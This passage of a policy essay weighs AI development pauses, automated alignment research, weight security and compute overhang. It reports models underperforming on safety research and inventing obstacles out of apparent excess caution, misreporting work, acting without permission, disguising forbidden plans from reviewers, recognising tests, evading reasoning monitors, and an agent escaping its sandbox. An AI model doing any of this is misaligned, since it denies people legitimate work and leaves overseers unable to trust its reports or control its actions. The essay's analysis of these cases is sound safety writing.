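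The figures in the toy model are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The underlying disagreement is about whether the field already has a basic framework for aligning very capable systems. Soares expects that once such a framework exists, many engineers could build on it in parallel. Companies that treat alignment as training, testing and monitoring are in effect assuming that it already exists, so in their view more staff can partly replace more time. Someone who thinks the framework is still missing will value extra years more than extra staff, and will expect little from six extra weeks.

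### AI systems as alignment researchers

AI changes this calculation because it can do more work in parallel than any company could hire people to do. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) presented an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with a harmful request) with little human help. A month later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) raised the broader question of whether models that help build their successors faster can also speed up alignment research.

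The August study by Chen and colleagues is a more thorough test. Besides sycophancy, jailbreaks and power-seeking, they chose these failures:

- deception, or stating something the model has shown it knows to be false;
- hallucination, or making claims that a given source does not support;
- prompt injection, or obeying an instruction hidden in the data the model is processing;
- reward hacking, or exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants;
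- social bias;
- privacy violation;
- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure they picked a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion weights, that showed it clearly. Four AI agents first surveyed the literature. Then five automated researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round a researcher proposed a method and wrote it up before seeing any result. A monitoring model checked the code, the researcher trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. All five could read one another's results.

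The score measures how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method covers. If the untrained model scores $b$ on a test whose maximum is 1, and the trained model scores $s$, the method has closed

$$c = \frac{s - b}{1 - b}$$

of the gap. The researchers had to raise the geometric mean of $c$ over three to five tests. A method that closes 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another therefore gets 30%, not 50%, and a method that fails completely on one test gets zero. This forces a general improvement, and it matters, because optimising for a single test gave results that did not generalise.

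Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. They also beat the untrained models on a test the automated researchers had never seen, and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour and a human $150. The automated researchers did no better when Chen and colleagues gave them a human idea to start from than when they chose their own.

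The comparison on deception, where automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and humans closed 20%, overstates the automated researchers' advantage. The 85% is the best result from each automated run, averaged over several runs, while the 20% is the average of six people's proposals. The best automated method on deception was only 20% better than the best human one. The humans also could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the automated researchers picked their winner from about 150 scored attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't direct. They take it as a case for dividing the work, with people choosing what to measure and AI searching for methods that people then refine.

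The checks on side effects were also loose. The rule was to reject any method that damaged a model's general ability, but the test samples were so small that a method could lower a benchmark score by around 11 points and still pass. All ten winning methods lowered scores for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. About 2.4% of the attempts involved cheating, mostly by retraining the same model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight cases a researcher tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. No cheating attempt became a reported method, but Chen and colleagues warn that a model that tried harder to evade detection might get through.

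The larger limit is that all these failures already had tests. Research on unnoticed failures, or on how to supervise a system smarter than its supervisors, has no score to improve. Chen and colleagues expect trouble even with failures that people can measure. Harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and researchers would need many such runs to see them reliably. Capability research gets faster feedback, so alignment research may improve more slowly even if AI does both.

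### When the AI researcher holds back

AI labour can also be less useful for safety work than for other work. In August 2026 OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was inventing obstacles and abandoning working solutions on alignment tasks. One researcher made no progress for days on a project about sabotage by models, then progressed quickly after switching to another model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

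OpenAI then gave Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content, changing only names, comments and documentation so that one looked like safety research and the other like capability research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden checklist in the safety version and 16% in the capability version. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, showed almost no difference. The gap hardly shrank when OpenAI left out cases where Astra openly refused, but it fell to 0.75 percentage points when OpenAI left out every case where Astra's reasoning included even a brief ethical worry.

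OpenAI found no sign that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research and thinks the most likely cause is excessive caution. Consistent with that explanation, instructions to be careful made the gap 50% larger. But according to thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Soares took the result as a sign that nobody knows what is going on inside these systems and that it is time to back off. Whatever the cause, researchers who rely on such a model could conclude that a method doesn't work when the model never properly tried it. OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not flag most of the sessions.

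### What a pause adds in researcher-years

One argument against a pause is that, if AI does most alignment research, pausing could defeat its own purpose by withholding the next models, which would be better researchers. But a study by Chen and colleagues suggests that existing models can do at least some of the work. They had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8, and in about 60 hours it closed 65% of the gap. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72%. Both figures come from the kind of audit Sonnet 5 was optimising for, so the real difference may be larger. Still, for failures that people can measure, using a slightly weaker researcher is not obviously a handicap.

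A worked example shows what the objection gets right and wrong. Its figures are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose 1,000 people work full time on technical alignment. Counting only human labour, a six-week pause gives 115 researcher-years and a twelve-month pause gives 1,000. One company pausing alone gains far less. If the staff Anthropic is moving to safety work number 150, they would contribute 17 researcher-years in six weeks. If they stayed for a year they would contribute 150, but the company could have moved them without delaying anything.

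80,000 Hours (2026), a career-advice nonprofit, reports that OpenAI says its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. If the whole field had that ratio, AI would add 3,000 researcher-years a year. This estimate is generous, since a day of agent work is probably worth less than a day of a good researcher's. Suppose also that AI labour doubles every six months while the frontier advances, and stays constant during a pause.

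| Researcher-years of alignment work | Six weeks | Twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| During a pause, human labour only | 115 | 1,000 |
| During a pause, human and AI labour | 462 | 4,000 |
| Over the same period without a pause, human and AI labour | 491 | 7,490 |

During a twelve-month pause, people and AI complete little more than half the research they would have completed with unpaused progress, but without the pause the frontier also advances by a year. It is fairer to compare how much research they complete before models reach some dangerous level. If that level is one year of normal progress away, they complete 7,490 researcher-years first without a pause and 11,490 with a twelve-month pause, because the better AI researchers still arrive, only a year later. That is an increase of 53%, compared with 6% for a six-week pause.

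So a pause delays the AI systems that would be the best researchers, but it delays the danger by the same amount, unless only one company stops and its rivals carry on. The gain also shrinks if AI works less well on safety. If all AI alignment labour lost as much as Astra did on OpenAI's checklist, a twelve-month pause would add about 2,900 researcher-years instead of 4,000. The table is of little use for serial research, where each step depends on the last. A twelve-month pause adds only twelve months of that, unless AI can think through the steps faster than people do, which may be the best argument for letting the frontier advance a little further before pausing.

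### Whether results hold for stronger models

What researchers learn during a pause is useful only if it still holds after the next jump in capability. Encouragingly, Chen and colleagues' fixes worked on larger models. But all of those models were far weaker than today's frontier models, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains last when a model later goes through heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, as frontier models do.

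Soares expects a "sharp left turn", when a system's abilities suddenly become general but its alignment fails to generalise as well, so that many of the properties researchers had established stop holding. If he is right, a year spent perfecting methods on pre-turn models could give researchers false confidence. Nobody can test this in advance, because the systems in question don't exist yet. If capability rose gradually and old results kept holding when researchers rechecked them on each new model, that would be evidence against his view, though not conclusive.

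The tools for checking alignment already seem to work less well on more capable models. OpenAI says that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Astra recognised about half of its safety tests as tests, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. The later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising tests and in some tests was better at evading monitors of its reasoning, according to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

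This weakens the fourth premise, but it also gives a reason to slow down. If each generation is harder to inspect, researchers can learn more from a month with a model they can still partly inspect than from a month with its successor. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano takes roughly this position. According to thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, he would halt frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready, and he puts the chance of disaster at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can. He also doubts that the companies' current risk assessments would catch a problem in time. A pause long enough to fix those assessments would help even if no particular training method still worked afterward.

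### What the pauses of 2026 achieved

In August 2026, after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. According to 80,000 Hours, the testers told the company that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The extra testing revealed a limit of OpenAI's tests but didn't change its decision.

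The September pause followed a more specific failure. The agent that escaped its sealed environment had reached a public chatbot through a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A company can fix that kind of delay in a few weeks.

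OpenAI's next models give outsiders a rough check on alignment progress. GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company abandoned that month, was less likely to give up on hard tasks, but it sometimes acted without permission and misreported what it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It was also less resistant to jailbreaks, so OpenAI adjusted when the model refuses risky requests. thezvi considers equal scores a step backward, because alignment gets harder with each model and the tests become easier for models to recognize as tests.

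These results don't show that the pause was wasted. Alignment scores would not reflect better containment, and the model might have been worse without the extra time. Only OpenAI could say what the pause changed, and it has a motive to say the time was well spent.

In describing its current delay, Anthropic said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company is also replacing outside software with its own and improving its training data and reinforcement learning tasks. Before adopting important new methods, it checks whether they make models harder to monitor.

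The only large number on that list concerns security flaws. Fixing them makes Anthropic's models harder to steal and may make it harder for a misbehaving model to escape, but it doesn't make a model better aligned. The alignment work is too recent to have shown results in a new model, since pretraining of the next one starts in January at the earliest. The six weeks are only 6 to 12% of the year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

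Anthropic's embedded evaluators are in the best position to confirm what the company did with the time. Within the limits of their access, they can check whether staff moved and whether new safeguards are in place. They would find it harder to establish whether the next model is better aligned, because they would have to rely on much the same tests that Astra has learned to recognise.

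## What extra time buys besides alignment research

Anthropic's 18,000 security fixes required no progress in alignment. Extra time can also help people outside the AI companies. Software firms can repair their programs before criminals get models that can break them, legislators can pass rules, and workers can find other jobs. Much of this work can go on while frontier models improve. A slowdown doesn't make it finish sooner, but models are less capable when it is done.

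METR's measure of task length gives a rough idea of how much less capable. It is the length of the tasks, in hours of a skilled person's time, that a model completes half the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a doubling time of roughly four months, although METR's tests can no longer place the best models reliably. If a job takes $D$ months and developers pause for $P$ of them, then by the time the job is done, task length will have grown by a factor of

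$$G = 2^{(D-P)/4}$$

if progress resumes at its old rate. For a one-year job the factor is 8 without a pause, 6.3 with a six-week pause and 2.8 with a six-month one. A five-year job lasts for 15 doublings without a pause and 13.5 with a six-month one, and an institution would be hopelessly behind in both cases. The trend may not last that long, but a short pause clearly does most for jobs that take months, not years.

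### Protecting model weights

Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without its developer's safeguards, and a rival developer also saves the cost of training. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) grade defences against such theft on five levels. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and level 5 is meant to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues thought companies could take most of the urgent steps, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, within about a year. Defences against the most capable attackers might take five years.

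According to the newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap*, frontier companies are at roughly level 3. In April 2026 outsiders reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic was withholding from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. They did not need a state's resources, though using a model is much less serious than stealing its weights.

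Much of the time needed for stronger security goes into construction and procurement. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would have companies develop their most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections, and keep each set of machines with access to the weights in a single shielded building. The chips would have to protect a model even if an attacker controlled the computer around them, and chip makers need years to develop such features. The task force behind the draft wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate level 5 security within six months of choosing to.

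Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that government and industry can build the tools for security level 5 without slowing AI development. Using them would probably slow it, because only approved code could run near the model weights and training one model across several sites might become infeasible. A company that switched to level 5 alone would probably fall behind its rivals. A general pause would remove that disadvantage, and six months might be enough for the switch if the facilities already existed.

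RAND, the research organisation that published the five levels, consulted experts who disagreed most about the top ones (RAND, 2024). Some thought that level 3 measures would stop every attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. If either group is right, extra time for security is much less useful. Extra time does less to protect training methods than to protect weights, because people carry the methods in their heads as well as in code and documents. A later RAND report therefore treats the methods as far harder to contain. A pause also gives thieves more reason to steal models, since a stolen model normally falls behind within months but would stay at the frontier for as long as the pause lasted.

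### Repairing software and preparing for biological attacks

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview was in effect an experiment in buying time for defenders. In April 2026 the company gave the model to about 50 organisations, many of them responsible for important software, so they could fix flaws in their software before attackers had a similar model. It added about 150 more organisations in June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

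According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Repairs to open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, were much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Many patches were not yet due, because finders by convention keep a flaw secret for 90 days to give maintainers time to fix it.

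By November that explanation was much weaker. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a researcher at the security company VulnCheck had found only 217 flaws marked as fixed. VulnCheck's full analysis, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), gives the total as 37,966 findings, so about 0.6% were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes.

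Maintainers sometimes patch a flaw without announcing it, so the true number of fixes is probably higher. Some findings were also not worth fixing, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. But in June, Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details behind its figures. Anthropic later claimed that its partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), but that figure is for flaws found, not flaws repaired.

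Large companies used the time better. Microsoft had shipped more than 5,100 security fixes by mid-November, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Microsoft can pay people to repair its code, but most open-source projects cannot. Paying maintainers might therefore make software safer than another month of delay would.

Attackers have so far exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, so the backlog is less alarming than its size suggests. The danger will grow if attackers get equally good tools. The developers of OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely, have seen several cases of a researcher independently finding a flaw that AI tools had already identified.

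Developers can keep training while this work goes on, but they have to hold back release. Stronger models help defenders because they find more vulnerabilities. But every company with a comparable model must hold back too, and Anthropic expected many to have one soon. A general slowdown would give defenders a longer head start than one company could by holding back alone.

Biological defences take longer to build than software defences. A software company can patch millions of computers overnight, but a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulators, according to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Governments can move faster in an emergency, and in 2020 they authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. Amodei wants regulators to decide now when they will accept AI simulations in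 place of some tests, and thinks faster approval may help with biodefence. A six-month pause covers about a fifteenth of the usual approval time, so such a reform could matter more than the pause. This work can also continue without a pause in training, and stronger models may help to design the drugs. However, developers would still need to keep models that can help build a pathogen out of the wrong hands, because nobody can recall weights once they are public.

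### Making law and building regulators

The European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, in April 2021. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, applied from August 2025. The Commission could enforce those duties only from August 2026, five years and three months after the proposal, or almost 16 doublings at today's rate. The proposal predated ChatGPT and had no rules for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add them during the negotiations.

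Legislators can work while AI advances, but the technology they are regulating may change before they finish. Amodei says the same of the US Congress, which can take several years to act, and worries that even the measures policymakers were considering in 2026 were at least a year out of date. A pause would keep the technology from changing while legislators work, a benefit it would not offer chip makers or software maintainers.

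Regulation can also come too early. Amodei argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed laws might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic supported disclosure rules instead. He thinks the risks are now clear enough for binding rules, such as mandatory testing.

No pause that companies have seriously proposed for themselves would last as long as the EU's process for regulating AI. A one-year pause might cover the last stage of such a process, in which a new regulator hires staff, writes tests and learns to use its powers. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, began work in 2024, about two years before it could impose penalties.

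A regulator also needs time to understand what it sees. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from their agents in May 2026 but grasped its significance only after an audit in July (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Say No?*). They had full access and still needed two months, or half a doubling period, so an outside agency would probably need longer.

### Lost jobs and public debate

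If all frontier training stopped, employers would still find new uses for the models they have, and workers would still lose jobs as a result. A pause would therefore prevent only the additional job losses that stronger models would cause.

Amodei wants governments to gain time more directly, by slowing job losses. He suggests retraining grants, tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take worse-paid work. If AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, he would add long-term income support. Governments could do all of this while frontier AI development continues.

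Labor markets can take far longer to adjust to a large shock than any likely pause would last. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied American regions that lost work to Chinese imports, and found that wages and employment there stayed depressed for at least a decade. A year's pause would be too short for workers to adjust to such a change, but it could give a government time to set up wage insurance before millions of people needed it.

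Allowing time for public debate over whether to build superintelligence is a stronger reason to pause. If a company builds it while people are still arguing, their conclusion no longer matters. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue more generally that people control an irreversible decision only if they can prevent it beforehand. But nobody knows how long such a debate should last, or how to tell when it is over. The 2025 statement made public support a condition for building superintelligence but didn't specify how much would be enough.

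### Whether anyone would use the time

Governments often act after a shock. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed what Mythos Preview could do, which, as Axios put it, jolted the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper, although safety researchers had been issuing warnings for a decade. Amodei also says recent evidence of AI's power and risks, above all Mythos, made action possible. On this view, a pause could even delay regulation by postponing the events that prompt it.

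But while a shock gives legislators a reason to act, they still have to work out what to do. After the crash of 1987, American stock exchanges took a year to introduce automatic trading halts. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite such halts as rules that people wrote when they were calm so that nobody would have to decide in a panic. A pause soon after an incident would give legislators time to write rules while they still had the motive. Waiting for a bigger incident is a poor alternative if the next one might be irreversible.

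People may also waste the extra time, as the open-source backlog suggests they sometimes do, or spend it lobbying. An article from The Conversation, reprinted by EconoTimes as *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), suggests that a voluntary slowdown could delay strict legislation such as Sanders's bill. Whether it does depends partly on how the pause ends. If it ends on a fixed date, a company that dislikes regulation only has to wait. If it ends when a law takes effect, that company has a reason to get the law passed, but anyone who wants a permanent pause has a reason to block it. A fixed term that an agency can extend when specified work is unfinished would reduce both problems, though companies would then lobby the agency.

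A pause might also entrench the companies already ahead. According to the same article, expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller competitors from catching up, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. The leading companies could then turn from research to profits, and a coordinated pause would give them an excuse if their models had stopped improving anyway.

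How far this is true depends on the rule. A limit on capability binds only the companies that have reached it, so the leaders' advantage shrinks as others catch up. Costly requirements can increase that advantage, and some of them come with the security work that a pause is meant to allow. Nevo estimates that building full-scale level 5 data centres would take tens of billions of dollars, and he proposes that the government own them. Amodei's testing rules would spare small developers by applying only to models above a compute threshold. Neither proposal would help a company that had just caught up and had to pay for everything at once.

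The leading AI companies would not necessarily profit from stopping. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed up to $517 billion of compute agreements in the eleven months to August 2026, and many of them run for years whether or not the company trains anything. But whoever holds back a model also decides who may use it in the meantime. Anthropic chose the roughly 200 organisations that got Mythos Preview first, and a software firm outside that group had to defend itself with weaker tools.

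### How to tell whether a pause was well used

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a test for claims about control that also works for claims about a pause, though they don't ask anyone to slow down. They want a named person who is responsible, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop that somebody has used or tested. They also want each company to publish how long a model took to build and how long outsiders took to check it. They warn of "review debt", which builds up when a company starts on its next model before anyone has resolved the serious questions about the last one. A pause that didn't reduce review debt would do little for oversight.

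For the other kinds of work, the easiest numbers to publish usually measure effort, while the ones that matter measure protection.

| Work | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Securing weights | Money spent, flaws found | An outside team with an employee's access tries to steal the weights and fails |
| Repairing software | Flaws found and reported | The share of serious flaws that maintainers have patched and users have updated |
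| Biological defences | Research projects funded | A shorter time from a new pathogen to an approved treatment, shown in a drill |
| Law | Bills introduced, hearings held | A regulator with staff and a legal power to stop a release, which it has tested |
| Lost jobs | Studies commissioned | Displaced workers who receive payments or have found new work |
| Public debate | Petitions and events | A decision by an elected body that developers must follow |

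These numbers mean little without a baseline. Microsoft was already patching thousands of flaws without any general pause, so a company that pauses should record how fast the work was going beforehand and credit the pause only with the difference. It should also set its targets in advance, since Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a pass mark chosen afterwards tends to be set to match the result. Outsiders can judge whether Anthropic is right to end its current delay in January only if the company publishes beforehand how much progress is enough.

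## Overhang: whether progress catches up after a pause

A pause may make models improve faster once it ends. While training is paused, factories can go on making chips and researchers can go on finding better methods. This unused stock is usually called overhang. When training resumes, developers can use all of it at once, so the first new model may be much further ahead of its predecessor than usual. Nobody will have studied or got used to the models that would have come in between. Some people oppose a pause mainly because of overhang.

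Hardware overhang is the stock of chips that builds up during a pause, and algorithmic overhang is the set of methods that researchers find but nobody applies at full scale. A rule can stop one without the other, since a ban on making chips does not stop researchers from finding better ways to train models.

How much trouble an overhang causes depends on how much ground developers recover after a pause and how quickly they recover it. After a one-year pause, a developer might resume at its old rate and stay a year behind where it would have been, or it might jump within months to the level it would have reached without the pause. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman treats these as two simplified models and thinks the truth is somewhere between them, though he doesn't know where. A developer that recovers only half the lost ground is still six months behind, even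 if the recovery is sudden. One that recovers all of it over three years eventually has no delay left, but it builds intermediate models along the way.

Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker than GPT-4 a model would have been if someone had trained it with the same compute in 2018. If it would have been only slightly weaker, chips drive progress and developers can quickly make up lost ground after a pause. If it would have been far weaker, developers need methods and experience that chips cannot replace.

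### The objection in 2023

In early 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, written by Sam Altman, argued for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company defined as AI generally smarter than humans. Altman also wrote that many at OpenAI thought it would be safest for AGI to arrive soon and then improve slowly, partly because an early arrival would leave "less of a compute overhang". The reasoning is presumably that once AI can do AI research, each additional chip can run more copies of the AI researcher, so improvement would be slower if fewer chips existed at that point.

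This argument supports limiting chips as much as it supports hurrying. A company that hurries towards AGI while buying chips as fast as it can loses much of the benefit it claims for getting there early. OpenAI's remark about limiting the growth of compute, which the signatories of the 2023 open letter cited, comes from the same post.

In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that overhang is a reason not to pause. She thinks nearly all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps in capability. When each system is only modestly stronger than the last, developers can notice and correct mistakes, and use well-tested older models to help align the new one. After a jump, they may get only one attempt at alignment. She noted that most proposals of the time, including the open letter of March 2023, did not restrict chip development. The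 computing power a dollar buys doubled every two and a half years from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, AI systems would run 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after twenty years.

Part of this gain in capability would come during a ban on training. Belrose notes that existing models do better when they can generate many ideas, compare them and check their own work, and cheaper chips make that affordable. This early gain would make the ban less effective but also make the final jump smaller.

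Her comparison assumes that progress without a pause would be gradual. She argued that it would be, partly because each addition of compute improves a model less than the last. That was a reasonable expectation in 2023, but by September 2026 Amodei wanted a slowdown because AI was speeding up its own development. If continued training leads to an intelligence explosion, avoiding a pause might not preserve the gradual progress she wanted. Diminishing returns also weaken her conclusion, because they limit how much a sudden addition of compute after a pause could improve a model.

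*Against "argument from overhang risk"* distinguishes the claim that overhang makes a pause harmful from the weaker claim that it makes a pause less helpful than one might think. People often confuse the two. A worked example shows how much progress would have to catch up after a pause for the stronger claim to be true.

### A one-year halt in numbers

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose the largest training run before a pause uses $C$ operations. Without the pause, the largest run a year later would use about $5C$ at that rate.

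Suppose training stops for a year but factories keep making chips. If developers can use all the new hardware when the pause ends, their first run also uses $5C$, and they catch up completely in one step. If chip production stops as well, they have the same chips as before, so their first run uses about $C$ and growth resumes from there a year late.

Better methods add to this. In a 2025 study of how researchers develop them, Peter Barnett of MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. A run of $5C$ operations with methods three times as efficient is equivalent to $15C$ operations with the old methods, so its effective compute is $15C$.

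For a pause of $P$ years, let $h$ be the share of normal hardware growth that continues (0 if it stops, 1 if nothing changes) and $a$ the same share for methods. The first run after the pause can then have an effective compute of

$$E = C \cdot 5^{hP} \cdot 3^{aP}.$$

Normal progress multiplies effective compute by 15 a year, so the jump is worth a fraction

$$k = \frac{h \ln 5 + a \ln 3}{\ln 15} \approx 0.59h + 0.41a$$

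of the time that the pause lasted. The rest, $(1-k)P$, is delay that developers do not recover immediately.

| What stops for a year | Operations in the first new run | Gain from methods | Effective compute | Normal progress in the jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training only | $5C$ | 3× | $15C$ | 12 months |
| Training and research on methods | $5C$ | 1× | $5C$ | 7 months |
| Training and chip production | $C$ | 3× | $3C$ | 5 months |
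| All three | $C$ | 1× | $C$ | None |

If a developer normally finishes four models a year, each has about twice the effective compute of the one before. A fifteenfold jump would skip three of these models. Pretraining would still take months after the pause, and the developer could test partly trained versions along the way. It could also train a smaller model first, though competition with rivals would give it a reason not to.

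In the first row, the pause delays nothing. Researchers spend a year studying one model instead of four increasingly capable ones, which may well be worse. In the other rows, they lose some intermediate models, but dangerous capabilities also arrive later, by five months if research stops, seven if chip production stops and a year if both do. A pause therefore does net harm only if progress catches up almost fully or the skipped models would have been very valuable to study.

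Short pauses raise little concern about overhang. Effective compute normally grows by a factor of about 1.4 in six weeks, the length of Anthropic's delay. That is less than the usual increase from one model to the next, so a jump after the delay would pose little danger.

The table simplifies the hardware side, because some of the fivefold growth comes from longer training runs rather than more chips. Epoch AI estimates that runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, so a developer with no new chips could still increase its compute a little. It could also rent chips from other users. A halt in chip production limits a hardware overhang but doesn't remove any overhang that already exists.

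The figure for methods is less certain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about three times a year using a different measure, the falling price of running open models after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gave estimates higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. Amodei guessed about four times a year in 2025, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

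MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher estimate. It tracks the least compute with which anyone has matched each capability level and weights the levels by judgement. At 60 times a year, a year without training or chip production would still end in a jump equal to almost nine months of progress. But the paper measures how little compute a developer needs to match a capability that already exists, and others may have shown the developer how to do it. It is therefore better evidence of how fast followers catch up with the leaders than of how far the leaders could jump. All these estimates rest mostly on data from before 2026, when AI began to contribute much more to research.

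### Whether factories keep making chips

Over a single year, $h$ would probably stay close to 1. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so developers would spend a one-year pause filling buildings they had already begun. Most AI chips also do something other than train frontier models. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute, and it had found in March that final training runs account for a minority of companies' spending on research and development compute. During a pause, people would keep using existing models, and companies would keep buying chips to run them.

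Progress would be less likely to catch up quickly after a ban lasting many years. AI Impacts' late 2023 review, *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, argues that investors pay for new technologies largely because they expect much more from them later. A ban would remove that expectation. Capital could return quickly when the ban ended, but students would have chosen other careers and experienced staff would have moved on. Chip makers would also have less reason to improve the chips AI uses, since AI is one of the main markets for them. Stein-Perlman adds that better models bring in revenue, which pays for larger training runs, so a company that has not been improving its models will have less money to catch up with.

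Belrose's ten- and twenty-year figures are therefore too high if they assume that chip development continues undisturbed, but the effect may still be large. Epoch AI recently put growth in the computing power a dollar buys at 49% a year, which would multiply it about 54 times in ten years. If a ban slowed progress so that ten years brought only five years' worth of improvement, a dollar would still buy about seven times as much. Her figures also concern price, but the danger after a one-year pause comes mainly from the number of chips. In a year, the computing power a dollar buys grows by only about half, while the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5 times.

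The fivefold trend may be ending. Training runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach that limit around 2027. The leading companies' computing power has also been growing faster than the total supply of chips, and Epoch AI warns in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that this cannot continue once they hold most of the supply. If the trend slows, the chips built up during a year's pause would allow a smaller jump than the table shows.

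### Whether new methods need large experiments

If researchers need huge training runs to find better methods, a halt in training would stop much of the algorithmic progress too. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) looked for evidence on this in 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. For each improvement, he added up the compute of all the experiments in the original paper and estimated how powerful the hardware was.

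Many of the experiments were small. The transformer, the design underlying today's language models, took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations on one machine with eight chips. A limit equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 improvements, as would a limit of eight Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip of 2023. Nine improvements took almost no operations because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though researchers often needed many chips to test them.

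The finding is a problem for a rule that restricts only compute. MIRI's draft treaty, written by Scher, Barnett and colleagues, would leave training runs below $10^{22}$ operations unsupervised, and GPT-2 took about a tenth of that. It would also let people keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Researchers could have developed half of the improvements on Barnett's list with that much hardware. This is why the draft restricts research as well as compute.

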